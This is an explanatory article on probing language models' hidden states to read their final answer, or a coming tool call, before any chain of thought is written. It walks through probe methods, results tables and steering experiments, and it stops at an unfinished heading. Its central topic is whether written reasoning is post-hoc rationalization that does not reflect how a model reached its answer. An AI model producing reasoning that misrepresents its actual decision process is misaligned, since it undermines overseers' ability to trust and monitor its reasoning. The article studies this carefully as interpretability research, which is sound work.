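# Reading a language model's final answer from its activations before it writes any reasoning

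## Chains of thought, hidden states and the question of when an answer is formed

A chain of thought (CoT) is the text a language model writes before its final answer, usually a series of steps that lead up to it. Writing these steps improves accuracy on many tasks. People can also read them to try to learn why the model gave its answer. How much they learn depends on faithfulness, the degree to which the written reasoning reflects the process that produced the answer.

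If a model's answer is already fixed when it starts writing its reasoning, the reasoning may only justify that answer, and so be unfaithful to how the model reached it. This suspicion grew out of behavioural tests in 2023, in which Lanham and colleagues cut a model's reasoning short or put mistakes into it and found that on some tasks the answer stayed the same. Later, in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) recorded the internal state of several small models just before the reasoning began. On most of their yes-or-no tasks, a very simple classifier could predict the final answer from that state. Researchers disagree about whether this means the model has already decided.

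### One question, from prompt to answer

In one of the tasks, the model judges whether a sentence about sport is plausible, such as "Kylian Mbappe went in studs up". The options are (A) no and (B) yes. Mbappé is a footballer and "studs up" describes a dangerous kind of tackle, so the right answer is yes. Four worked examples, each with a short chain of thought, come before the question, and the prompt ends with "Let's think step by step:".

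Software first splits this prompt into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The list has 2,560 entries in Qwen3.5-4B and 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B, two models examined in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes two operations in each layer: attention, which lets the vector at one position take in information from other positions, and a feed-forward step, which transforms each vector on its own. Each operation adds its result to the vector already at that position, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. In a model that generates text, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions.

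A hidden state, or activation, is the vector at one layer and one token position. The most important hidden states here are those at the colon that ends "Let's think step by step:". This colon is the pre-reasoning position, the last token before the reasoning begins. Its hidden states can draw on the whole prompt but not on anything the model writes afterwards.

After its last layer, the model converts the colon's vector into a probability for every possible next token. Software draws one token, appends it to the prompt, and runs the model again on the longer text. A reply built this way might state that Mbappé is a footballer, then that going in studs up is part of football, and end with "The best answer is: (B)".

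Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that the pass through the layers is deterministic, while the sampling of each token usually is not. The prompt alone therefore fixes the hidden state at its final colon, so that state cannot hold any information about the answer that the prompt lacks. Because the tokens after the colon usually depend on chance, two runs from the same state can end in different answers.

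### Why writing adds computation

Every forward pass uses the same number of layers, whether the question is trivial or very hard. A longer prompt adds more positions to process in parallel, but no more layers. Within a pass, results move only from lower layers to higher ones, because attention at each layer reads the vectors from the layer below. A single pass therefore cannot complete a calculation that needs more consecutive steps than its layers can perform.

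Writing a token gets around this. The token that comes out at the top goes back in at the bottom, where the whole stack can work on it. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, describe each written token as "a kind of recurrent state". In their notation the model is a function $f$ that maps a text to its next token, and a dot joins two pieces of text:

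$$f^0(x) = x, \qquad f^{k+1}(x) = f^k(x) \cdot f(f^k(x))$$

After $k$ steps the input contains the original prompt $x$ and the outputs of $k$ earlier passes.

The gain depends on how much the model writes. With no intermediate tokens, a transformer (the type of network behind almost all current language models) can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, those that circuits of constant depth can solve however long the input is. Under standard conjectures, this excludes tracking an arbitrary finite-state machine through a long input or checking whether a path connects two nodes in a directed graph. Merrill and Sabharwal show that writing a logarithmic number of tokens, relative to the input length, adds very little. A linear number lets the transformer track any finite-state machine, given a slight change to how it normalises its vectors. With a polynomial number, it can solve exactly the problems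 that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that with $T$ steps of reasoning, a constant-depth transformer can solve anything that a Boolean circuit of size $T$ can.

Early measurements also found that models were more accurate when they wrote out intermediate steps. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) cites a model with six billion parameters whose accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 20.6% to 5.2% when its developers trained it to answer without intermediate steps. Another model's accuracy at evaluating polynomials rose from 8.8% to 20.1% when it wrote out its steps.

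None of this proves that a model needs its chain of thought for a particular question, because the theorems concern inputs that grow without limit. The question about Mbappé requires recalling two facts and comparing them, which a model could well do in one pass. When Cox and colleagues had Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, answer the sports questions immediately, it got 77.8% right, compared with 89.0% when it used a chain of thought. The written steps seem to be unnecessary for most of these questions and to help with a minority.

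When the model writes "(B)", it can attend to the reasoning text and also to the hidden states at the colon and every other prompt token. The answer may depend on the written steps, on the earlier states directly, or on both, and nobody can tell which by reading the text.

### Probes, and two kinds of model

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict something from hidden states, in this case the model's final answer. They run the model on many questions, save the hidden state at the pre-reasoning position each time, let the model finish, and label each saved state with the model's eventual answer, right or wrong. They fit the probe on some of these pairs and test it on the rest. The answer is decodable if the probe beats a stated baseline on the held-out questions. A common score is the AUC, the chance that the probe ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case,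 where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On the sports questions, Cox and colleagues measured 0.956 for Gemma 2 9B. The answer the probe reads at this position is called the early answer, whether or not the model has settled on it. Because the prompt already fixes the hidden state, a powerful enough classifier might solve the question by itself. A very simple probe mostly cannot do this, so its success suggests that the model has done much of the computation in that single pass.

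The experiments cover instruction-tuned models and reasoning models. An instruction-tuned model is trained to follow requests, and it writes a chain of thought, often just a few sentences, when the prompt asks for one. Cox and colleagues used five such models in their main experiments. A reasoning model, such as DeepSeek-R1 or GPT-OSS, is trained further, usually by reinforcement learning, to write long reasoning before it answers. Special markers enclose that reasoning, so the pre-reasoning position comes just before the first token of the "thinking" segment. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) used activations at that position to predict whether a model would call an external tool. Some models can work either way. Han and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-4B with thinking disabled and asked for a rationale in the prompt, so the model wrote the rationale as part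 of its ordinary output.

Results from instruction-tuned models may not carry over to reasoning models. Reinforcement learning rewards reasoning text that ends in correct answers, which could make the answer depend more on the text. Cox and colleagues suggest this too, after testing one reasoning model, GPT-OSS 20B. Its final answers were considerably harder to read from activations before the reasoning began than those of the instruction-tuned models on every task except Anachronisms, which asks whether a sentence contains something out of its time, such as an iPhone at Iwo Jima.

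### Four claims that are easy to run together

A high probe score invites a quick slide from "the answer is readable" to "the reasoning is a sham". Four separate claims lie along the way:

- The answer is decodable early: a probe at the pre-reasoning position predicts it better than the baseline.
- The model is committed to the answer: it is settled, so that the reasoning that follows would not ordinarily change it.
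- The early state causes the final answer: a change to that state would change the answer.
- The written reasoning is post-hoc rationalization: it justifies an answer fixed beforehand and does not produce it.

The field's terms do not always distinguish between a readable answer and one the model has committed to. Cox and colleagues use the term "pre-committed answer", which presupposes commitment. Han and colleagues object to inferring commitment from a readable answer, and they draw on older work on probes that treats decodability and causal relevance as distinct properties.

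A probe can decode an answer from a model's activations even if the model has not committed to it. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, used a probe to track the answer throughout the reasoning of two large reasoning models. On easier recall questions, the probe did far better than chance from the very beginning. But one trace on the paper's web page shows a question about Python syntax where the probe's prediction started at option B and moved sharply to C at step 38, when the reasoning turned to a point about Python 3. A probe can therefore be right about most questions in a set while some of its early predictions reflect only leanings that later reasoning overturns.

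It is hard to define when a model commits to an answer. If the software always picks the most probable token, the prompt fixes the entire reply, so the answer is in a sense determined before the reasoning starts, even if the model needs every step to reach it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, call it a tautology to infer early commitment from replays of such a run. At each point in the reply, they compare the probabilities that the model gives to continuing with "yes" and with "no". They define commitment as starting at the first point where the eventual answer leads by a set margin and keeps the lead until the answer appears. Another method, the forced answer, is to cut the reasoning off and make the model answer at once. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, did this after every sentence on problems where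 reasoning helped, and often found a commitment point partway through the chain of thought.

The definition also needs the word "ordinarily" because an answer that is stable under the model's own reasoning can still change when the model is given reasoning it didn't produce. When Cox and colleagues replaced Qwen 2.5 7B's reasoning on Anachronisms with an ellipsis, only 6% of the answers changed. When they replaced it with reasoning that contained a planted error pointing to the opposite answer, 78% changed.

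Early commitment to an answer does not show that the state a probe reads causes that answer. Zhang and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B-Instruct whether the sum of four numbers was even and had it reply in five lines, with the verdict at the end. In all 96 runs, the model's preference for its eventual answer became stable before the verdict, on average about 17 tokens earlier. They then steered the model by adding a chosen vector to its hidden states as it ran. This shifted the balance between "yes" and "no" at that point but did not reliably flip the answer the model wrote. GPT-OSS 20B gave a similar result at the pre-reasoning position, though commitment was not tested directly. On Anachronisms, the probe's AUC exceeded 0.9, but steering along the probe's direction had a negligible effect. The model may work out the answer again from the prompt, which it can read throughout, or the steering may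 have been too crude, as Cox and colleagues concede is possible.

An early state can help cause the answer even when the written reasoning also affects it. This seems to be true of Gemma 2 9B on the sports questions. Steering along the probe's direction flipped its answers much more often than steering equally far in random directions. But when Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, 52% of a sample of 50 correct answers changed. That figure probably overstates the role of the text, because the same model got 77.8% right when the prompt asked for a direct answer and included examples of direct answers. Even so, that many changes would be unlikely if the reasoning contributed nothing. The early state might, for example, make the model more likely to write that Mbappé is a footballer, and the model then bases its answer on that statement.

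An early answer does not show whether the chain of thought is accurate. If the model reached "plausible" in a single pass by using the fact that Mbappé plays football, a chain of thought that cites this fact gives the right reason for the answer, even though it was written afterwards. If the chain of thought does misrepresent the process, that is not by itself evidence of an intent to mislead. Goodfire calls reasoning "performative" when it continues after the model's internal state already favours an answer, and states that it does not mean deception by the term.

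## How a probe reads the answer before the first reasoning token

The probe that scored 0.956 on Gemma 2 9B's sports answers is the difference between two averages of the model's activations. Cox and colleagues computed one difference for each task at every layer of each model.

### From saved states to a direction

Cox and colleagues first have a model answer 500 training questions, reasoning before each answer. A program finds the final "(A)" or "(B)" in each reply and translates the letter into what that option meant. In the question about Mbappé, a reply ending in "(B)" gets the label "yes". For each question, they also store the hidden state at the colon of "Let's think step by step:", one vector per layer.

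The training questions now form two groups, $D_{\text{yes}}$ and $D_{\text{no}}$, according to what the model answered, right or wrong. Write $\mathbf{x}_i$ for the stored state of question $i$ at some layer. Averaging each group and subtracting gives the probe $\mathbf{w}$ for that layer:

$$\boldsymbol{\mu}_c = \frac{1}{|D_c|}\sum_{i \in D_c} \mathbf{x}_i \quad (c = \text{yes}, \text{no}), \qquad \mathbf{w} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{yes}} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{no}}$$

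The vector $\mathbf{w}$ points from the average "no" state to the average "yes" state. Each stored state reflects details of its own question, such as which player it names, but these largely cancel when averaged over many questions. Anything all the states share, such as the colon, contributes equally to both averages, so subtracting one from the other removes it. The subtraction leaves the systematic differences between questions the model goes on to answer "yes" and those it answers "no".

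The test uses 500 other questions. The score of each one is the cosine of the angle between its state and the probe:

$$s_j = \cos(\mathbf{x}_j, \mathbf{w}) = \frac{\mathbf{x}_j \cdot \mathbf{w}}{\|\mathbf{x}_j\|\,\|\mathbf{w}\|}$$

A state that points the same way as $\mathbf{w}$ scores 1, a state at right angles to it scores 0, and a state that points the opposite way scores −1. If the probe works, questions that the model ends up answering "yes" score higher than those it answers "no". The AUC measures how often that holds across all pairs of one "yes" question $j$ and one "no" question $k$, with a tie counting as half:

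$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{n_{\text{yes}}\, n_{\text{no}}} \sum_{j \in \text{yes}} \; \sum_{k \in \text{no}} \left( \mathbf{1}[s_j > s_k] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[s_j = s_k] \right)$$

Cox and colleagues repeat this at every layer and report the AUC of the best one.

### An example in two dimensions

Suppose hidden states had only two entries. On four training questions, the model answered "yes" from the states (3, 1) and (2, 2), and "no" from the states (1, 3) and (0, 2). The "yes" average is (2.5, 1.5) and the "no" average is (0.5, 2.5). Subtracting the "no" average from the "yes" average gives the probe, $\mathbf{w}$ = (2, −1). Here, a large first entry and a small second entry are associated with "yes".

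Four test questions then give these scores:

| Test state | Model's final answer | Dot product with (2, −1) | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2) | yes | 4 | 0.50 |
| (2, 3) | yes | 1 | 0.12 |
| (1, 1) | no | 1 | 0.32 |
| (1, 4) | no | −2 | −0.22 |

The two "yes" states and two "no" states form four yes-no pairs. The "yes" state (3, 2) ranks above both "no" states, while (2, 3) ranks above (1, 4) but not (1, 1). Three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75.

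The one mistake comes from using the cosine. The states (2, 3) and (1, 1) have the same dot product with the probe, but the cosine also divides by the length of the state, and (1, 1) is shorter. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026), which uses the same kind of probe to tell rhetorical questions from real ones, scores by the dot product alone. Doing that here would turn the mistake into a tie and raise the toy AUC to 0.875. In a real model the difference is probably small, because states at the same layer and token tend to have similar lengths.

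Cox and colleagues don't need to choose a cut-off between "yes" and "no", because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026), by contrast, classes a sentence as grammatical when its dot product is above zero. Under this rule, (1, 1) in the toy data would count as a "yes", since the point midway between the two training averages has a dot product of 1.

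### Why the labels are meanings and not letters

Cox and colleagues shuffle the options, so that "yes" is sometimes (A) and sometimes (B). If the order were fixed, a probe could succeed by detecting that the model leans towards one letter, and nobody could tell that leaning apart from a judgement about the sentence.

Once the order is random, the researchers have to label the states by the answer's meaning rather than its letter. For example, say the first entry of a state is +1 for "yes" and −1 for "no", the second is +1 for (A) and −1 for (B), and all four combinations occur equally often. If the researchers grouped the states by letter, the averages would be (0, 1) and (0, −1). The probe is the difference between the averages, so it would be (0, 2), which doesn't depend on the meaning. Grouping by meaning gives a probe of (2, 0), which doesn't depend on the letter.

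This works because "yes" means the same thing throughout a task. In ordinary multiple-choice questions, the options differ from question to question, so there is no fixed pair of meanings to average over. *Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs on multiple-choice question answering tasks* instead uses activations from the last few tokens of each option and the delimiter after it. It finds a direction in these activations that tracks whether the model treats that option as correct. A later position in the prompt, such as the final colon, could use this information through attention.

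### Why a difference of averages

The more common probe is logistic regression, which fits a weight to every entry of the hidden state to separate the two groups as well as possible, whereas the difference of averages has no weights to fit. Because a hidden state in these models has more entries than there are training questions, a fitted linear classifier can usually separate the training set perfectly, whatever the labels are.

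Cox and colleagues took the method from *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023), which studies whether language models represent the truth of simple factual statements. Marks and Tegmark call it mass-mean probing and give a geometrical argument for it. Suppose a "yes" moves the hidden state along (1, 0), while an unrelated property, such as sentence length, moves it along (1, 1). The two directions overlap, so sentence length affects any measurement along (1, 0). When the groups are separable, logistic regression converges on the boundary with the widest margin between them. If sentence length varies a lot, the resulting probe points along (1, −1), at right angles to (1, 1), so length does not affect its output. The difference of averages gives (1, 0), because long and short sentences are equally common in both groups and the effect of length cancels.

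Choosing (1, −1) is better for predicting answers to similar questions, while (1, 0) is better for finding the direction that represents the answer inside the model. Marks and Tegmark found that mass-mean probes classified about as well as logistic regression, and that intervening along the mass-mean directions had more effect on the model's output. Mass-mean probes therefore suit Cox and colleagues, who later steer the model along the probe's vector.

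When the test data come from the same source as the training data, Marks and Tegmark recommend correcting for overlapping properties by scoring with $\mathbf{w}^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{x}$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the states within the groups. This is the same as linear discriminant analysis. Cox and colleagues don't make this correction, so a better linear probe might predict the answer from the same states more accurately than theirs does.

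### Five models and four tasks

The main experiments use Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion. The models do two tasks besides the sports and anachronism questions. In Logical Deduction, a typical item describes three books on a shelf, with the blue book to the right of the orange one and the orange book to the right of the black one. The model judges whether "The black book is the leftmost" is plausible. In Social Chemistry, the model judges whether an action such as "Keeping things clean" is appropriate. The experiments sample replies at temperature 0.7, which makes the choice of each token partly random.

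The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first when the models answered directly and then when they used a chain of thought. The prompts for direct answers contained the same worked examples with the reasoning removed.

| Task | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 73.1 → 77.2 | 87.4 → 87.8 | 77.6 → 67.2 | 78.8 → 78.8 | 75.2 → 87.0 |
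| Social Chemistry | 78.6 → 81.2 | 89.8 → 88.6 | 85.8 → 85.4 | 88.0 → 86.6 | 87.0 → 86.4 |
| Sports | 67.2 → 76.4 | 77.8 → 89.0 | 66.4 → 74.2 | 69.8 → 81.0 | 79.6 → 87.0 |
| Logical Deduction | 62.4 → 62.2 | 65.4 → 89.6 | 64.2 → 67.6 | 72.4 → 83.2 | 78.4 → 88.6 |

The chain of thought makes almost no difference on Social Chemistry. Its effect on anachronisms ranges from a gain of 11.8 points to a loss of 10.4. The chain of thought helps every model on the sports questions and four of the five on Logical Deduction.

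The probes, reading the state before any of that reasoning exists, reach these AUCs:

| Task | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.988 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| Social Chemistry | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.993 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Sports | 0.924 | 0.956 | 0.808 | 0.903 | 0.961 |
| Logical Deduction | 0.688 | 0.878 | 0.707 | 0.690 | 0.778 |

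An AUC has to be converted to get a percentage of correct predictions. If the scores of the two groups follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.956 corresponds to about 89% correct at the best cut-off, and 0.69 to about 64%. On anachronisms and social judgements, the early answer almost always matches the final one. On most of the sports results, the two usually match, but there are a fair number of misses. For most models on Logical Deduction, the probe does only moderately better than guessing.

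These figures slightly overstate the probes' performance, because Cox and colleagues pick the best layer by its AUC on the test questions. With roughly 250 test questions for each answer, an AUC near 0.7 has a sampling error of about 0.02, so choosing the best of a few dozen layers may have raised the Logical Deduction scores by a few hundredths. This choice hardly affects scores near 1.

Cox and colleagues observe that the probes tend to do worse on tasks where the chain of thought helps more. This holds only loosely across the four tasks. Averaged over the models, reasoning adds about as much on sports (9.4 points) as on Logical Deduction (9.7 points), yet the average AUC is 0.91 on sports and 0.75 on Logical Deduction. Within Logical Deduction, the relation reverses at the extremes. Gemma 2 9B gains the most from reasoning, 24.2 points, and has the most readable answers, while Gemma 2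 2B gains nothing and has the least readable ones. The benefit of reasoning therefore cannot fully explain the low scores on this task.

On the reasoning model GPT-OSS 20B, only the anachronism probe scored above 0.9. Scores also dropped on Social Chemistry, where probes had scored above 0.99 on all five instruction-tuned models, so the drop is not limited to tasks that require several steps. Reinforcement learning may not be the reason, because GPT-OSS also comes from a different developer and is more than twice the size of the largest Gemma or Qwen model in the study. Results from a single model cannot separate these factors.

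### The probe follows the model's answer, not the truth

These models are usually right, so a probe that detected only the correct answer would usually predict the model's answer too. It would show that the model had computed something about the question, but it would fail on exactly the questions the model gets wrong.

Gemma 2 9B answered 87.8% of the anachronism questions correctly. Imagine a predictor that knows the true answer to every question and nothing else, and suppose that the model's "yes" and "no" answers are equally common and equally reliable. For a random pair of one "yes" and one "no", the predictor gets the order right if the model was right both times, which has a probability of 0.878² ≈ 0.771. If the model was wrong on exactly one of the two, the truth is the same for both and the predictor ties, with a probability of 2 × 0.878 × 0.122 ≈ 0.214. Its AUC is

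$$0.771 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.214) \approx 0.88$$

The probe scored 0.999. Even if all the model's errors were of one kind, such as reporting an anachronism where there was none, predicting its answers from the correct answers alone would score only about 0.90.

The contrast is larger for Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which got only 67.2% of the anachronism questions right after reasoning. On the same assumptions, the correct answers would predict the model's answers with an AUC of about 0.67, or 0.80 if all its errors were in the same direction, while the probe scored 0.988. If Cox and colleagues counted unparseable replies as errors, those two estimates would be somewhat higher, but it would take a great many such replies to bring them up to the probe's score.

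If a predictor of the truth gave degrees of confidence, its scores would partly reflect the model's errors, because models tend to err on hard questions and the predictor would be less sure on those. But as long as it ranks every true "yes" above every true "no", it must misorder any pair made up of one "yes" and one "no" from the model when both answers are wrong. If the errors are split evenly between the two answers, the predictor's AUC cannot exceed 1 − 0.328² ≈ 0.89 for Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Unless the errors are very uneven, the probe on that model must be picking up something that correlates with the model's wrong answers too.

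This model also did better without reasoning, at 77.6%. Its direct and reasoned answers therefore differ on at least about a tenth of the questions, and the state at the colon predicts the reasoned answers almost perfectly. Only one of the two prompts includes reasoning in its worked examples, so the model may already lean towards different answers before it writes anything.

A probe can have a near-perfect AUC even if some answers are not yet settled at the colon. Suppose that 5% of the answers depended entirely on the random choice of tokens during the reasoning, and that the probe scored these questions between the clear "yes" and the clear "no" cases. Chance would decide only the pairs in which both questions were undecided, which are 0.25% of all pairs, so the AUC could still be 0.999.

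### What the direction seems to encode

A vector that predicts "yes" could represent many things, such as the word "yes", a letter, or a judgement about the sentence. Cox and colleagues looked for clues by translating the probe into words. To score the possible next tokens, a language model multiplies its last vector by a table called the unembedding matrix, which has one row per token in its vocabulary. Doing the same with a vector from an earlier layer is called the logit lens. *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) describes the result as the words the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. Cox and colleagues applied the unembedding matrix to each probe and to its opposite, and listed the five highest-scoring tokens for both, leaving out tokens with non-alphabetic characters or capitals in the middle.

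Some of the lists are easy to interpret. The "yes" side of the anachronism probe includes "impossible" for three of the five models. For Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the "no" side on Social Chemistry includes "unacceptable", "prohibited" and "inappropriate", and the "no" side on Logical Deduction includes "contradictory" and "conflicting". For Gemma 2 2B, the "no" side on Social Chemistry includes "nightmare" and "Yikes". None of the lists contains "yes", "no" or the option letters.

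If a sentence describes something impossible, the correct answer is "yes" when the task asks whether it contains an anachronism and "no" when the task asks whether a sports event is plausible. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, "impossible" appears on the "yes" side of the probe direction for anachronisms and on the "no" side for sports. Similar words would appear on the same side in both tasks if the directions represented agreement in general. If they represent plausibility instead, an anachronism probe applied to the sports questions should tend to rank the answers in reverse.

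Cox and colleagues conclude that the probes recover general concepts such as plausibility or validity. They argue that a model is unlikely to have a dedicated feature for the claim that Lionel Messi could not have shot a free throw, but could well have one for "implausible", which is enough to reveal the answer to a particular question. They call such a concept the model's "pre-committed answer". A more cautious description is that the activations contain a judgment about the sentence that the model has not yet turned into a choice between (A) and (B).

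The evidence for this is thin. Most of the lists also contain fragments and words from other languages or computer code, and how well a probe predicts seems to have little to do with how well it translates into words. The anachronism probe for Qwen 2.5 7B has an AUC of 1.000, yet it gives "alic", "fold", "atatype", "abouts" and "unami" on its "yes" side. "Smartphone" appears on the "no" side, where the sentences should be free of anachronisms. Some apt words will appear by chance in forty lists of five tokens each, especially with a filter designed to favour readable tokens. The repeated appearance of "impossible" across models is harder to attribute to chance.

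Some of the noise may come from the logit lens itself. Zahedi and colleagues compared it with the Jacobian lens, which estimates how a small change at a given layer would affect the output after passing through the later layers. Each lens assigns a direction to every word. In the 34-layer model Gemma-3-4B-it, the two directions for the same word had an average cosine of only 0.06 at layer 8, 0.31 at layer 20 and 0.79 at layer 33. A probe from a middle layer could therefore point towards something that later layers turn into "impossible", even though the logit lens shows only fragments. Zahedi and colleagues also warn that a word found with a lens may play no part in the model's computation.

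They applied both lenses to the hidden states themselves, which requires no training on the model's answers. On questions that Gemma-3-4B-it answered correctly, the answer was often already the top word in the residual stream before the model wrote any reasoning. This happened on 89–92% of questions that required recalling a fact and 39–63% of those that needed several steps, while wrong alternatives appeared this way at most 5% of the time. So the early answer is visible even without the difference-of-averages probe. Ordering puzzles were the exception, as in Cox and colleagues' experiments, because the model solved them only while writing its last reasoning steps.

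## Early readouts of tool calls and forecasts

Most of the results so far come from instruction-tuned models that wrote a few sentences and then chose between two options. Esakkiraja and colleagues applied probes to reasoning models, and these probes predict, before the first reasoning token, whether the model will call a tool. Tools are outside services, such as a weather service or a booking system, that developers connect to a language model. To use one, the model writes a tool call, a short piece of structured text that software intercepts and runs.

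### Predicting whether the model will call a tool

The main experiments use two open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. Each prompt contains a request and a list of tools. In one prompt, the user writes "play baby Shark" and the only tool sets the volume. Qwen3-4B reasons that this tool cannot play a song and tells the user so, without calling it. Using the model's state before that reasoning, the probe estimated a 0.16 probability of a tool call.

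The main benchmark comes from *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) and has 3,652 test questions. On some of them the model should call a tool, and on the others it should ask for missing information or admit that it cannot help. Esakkiraja and colleagues made a second benchmark by combining two parts of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). In "Simple", one of the tools fits the request, and in "Irrelevance" none does. Ross and colleagues built their benchmark from BFCL questions, so the two are not fully independent.

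Esakkiraja and colleagues trained logistic regression probes to predict the action the model took, right or wrong. They trained a separate probe for each sampled layer at nine positions, from just before the reasoning to just after it. They tested each probe by cross-validation, training on four fifths of the examples and scoring the remaining fifth, then rotating until every fifth had been scored.

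Before the reasoning began, the AUC was above 0.9 for both models on both benchmarks, and above 0.95 in three of the four model-benchmark pairs. It dropped sharply about 5% of the way into the reasoning, then rose to nearly 1 by the end. The early prediction matched the one at the end in over 80% of cases.

That agreement adds little information beyond the AUC. The probe at the end almost always matches what the model then does, so agreeing with it is nearly the same as predicting the action correctly. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, an AUC of 0.90 corresponds to about 82% correct predictions and 0.95 to about 88%, so we would expect agreement of a little over 80%. For the remaining cases, up to a fifth of the total, we can't tell from the agreement figure whether the early probe was wrong about the model's leaning or the reasoning changed that leaning.

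GPT-OSS 20B showed the same pattern at both medium and high reasoning effort. Prediction was strong early, then weakened, then recovered, though the early and late predictions agreed less often. In Cox and colleagues' experiments, this model's yes-or-no answers had been hard to predict before the reasoning on most tasks. So reinforcement learning does not make every outcome unreadable before the reasoning, and the kind of task also seems to matter.

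### The drop early in the reasoning

Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest that thinking introduces uncertainty, perhaps as a way of checking the model's first inclination. On this view, the model actually reconsiders its choice, though it usually settles on the action it first favoured.

The timing makes this doubtful. Without steering, Qwen3-4B's reasoning averaged 158 to 537 tokens across groups of test examples, so the 5% mark falls around the 8th to 27th token. By then, in the "baby Shark" example, the model has restated the request, written that it must work out how to respond, and perhaps begun to mention the tool, but it has not yet given a reason for or against calling it.

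The drop could also occur because the token the probe reads during the reasoning varies between examples. Before the reasoning, the probe always reads the same token because every prompt ends with the same template, and the marker that closes the reasoning is also always the same. But the token 5% of the way through might be "user" in one example and part of a function's name in another. Much of the hidden state there reflects the current word and the next one, which makes it harder for a single set of weights to pick out the coming action.

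The model can also still use the information, because every later token can attend to the hidden states at the end of the prompt, which predict the final action well. A low score at the 5% mark shows only that the probe cannot predict the action well from the hidden state at that one token. To test whether the model's inclination had changed, researchers could cut off its reasoning there and force the model to act.

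The recovery is easier to explain, because by the end of its reasoning the model has usually written what it is about to do. Qwen3-4B, for example, writes that it should tell the user it can't play the song. A near-perfect score at that point may reflect little more than the text.

### What the prompt gives away

Choosing a tool call depends largely on comparing the request with the tool list, and both are in the prompt. The model has to detect that a volume control does not play songs, or that a weather tool requires a city and the user has not named one. Unlike putting three books in order, this does not require carrying an intermediate result from one step to the next. One forward pass may well be enough, so predicting the action early is much less surprising than predicting the result of a long calculation early would be.

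It also means that a probe could score well by detecting some feature of the prompt that usually goes with a call. The most obvious candidate is an empty tool list, but only 258 of the When2Call questions have one. Esakkiraja and colleagues give the share of tool calls as about 57%, which leaves roughly 1,570 examples without a call. If the model never called a tool when the list was empty, and a probe recognised those cases and guessed on all the others, its AUC would be only about 0.58. (By Ross and colleagues' count, a call is the right action on just 35% of the questions. The 57% may describe what the models did. With the lower share, the AUC would be 0.55.)

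Less obvious cues could help a probe much more. Ross and colleagues kept the original, human-written BFCL wording for the questions that call for a tool. For the rest, they had a language model, Mixtral 8x22B, either write a related question that the tool could not answer or rewrite the original to leave out a required detail. A probe might therefore partly be distinguishing human wording from Mixtral's. In BFCL's Irrelevance questions, the tools often have nothing to do with the request, so a probe could classify many of them correctly with a crude comparison of topics.

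Esakkiraja and colleagues report no baseline that predicts the action from the text alone, but a related experiment suggests that such a baseline could be strong. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used hidden states at the last prompt token to identify which tool a request needed. On the BFCL benchmark, a sentence encoder (a separate model that turns text into a vector) did about as well from the request alone. On another benchmark, with ten similar candidate tools, the encoder reached 75%, and the hidden states of three models reached between 43% and 77%. These tests predicted which tool a request needs, not whether the model will call one, but both depend heavily on the request's topic.

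A probe can accurately predict something the model does not act on. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, labelled a task as needing tools if the model failed it without them. Their probes predicted this need from the hidden states before the reply, with an AUC of 0.89 to 0.96 across six models. Yet the models often called tools they didn't need. Qwen3-1.7B, for example, made 864 calls on 750 easy tasks. The probes were reading something closer to the difficulty of the task than to a decision to call a tool.

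The prompt alone can also determine whether a model calls a tool. In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with Qwen3-8B with thinking turned off, so that its first token shows whether it is making a call. They built pairs of coding requests that differed in one verb, such as "write" and "discuss", and kept the pairs in which the change switched the model between calling a tool and replying in text. Across 200 held-out tasks, the average probability of a call was 0.85 for neutrally worded requests and 0.004 for requests to analyse or discuss. When they removed the part of the prompt that shows how to format a call, the probability fell almost to zero even for neutral requests.

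This supports both interpretations of the tool-call probes. A single pass can evidently complete the decision, at least when the model isn't asked to think, so a reasoning model's early state could well contain a decision too. But if one verb or a formatting example largely determines the action, a probe can predict the action by detecting that verb or example rather than a decision. Esakkiraja and colleagues changed some actions by steering, which is better evidence of a link to behaviour than the AUC.

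### Predicting whether a forecast will prove right

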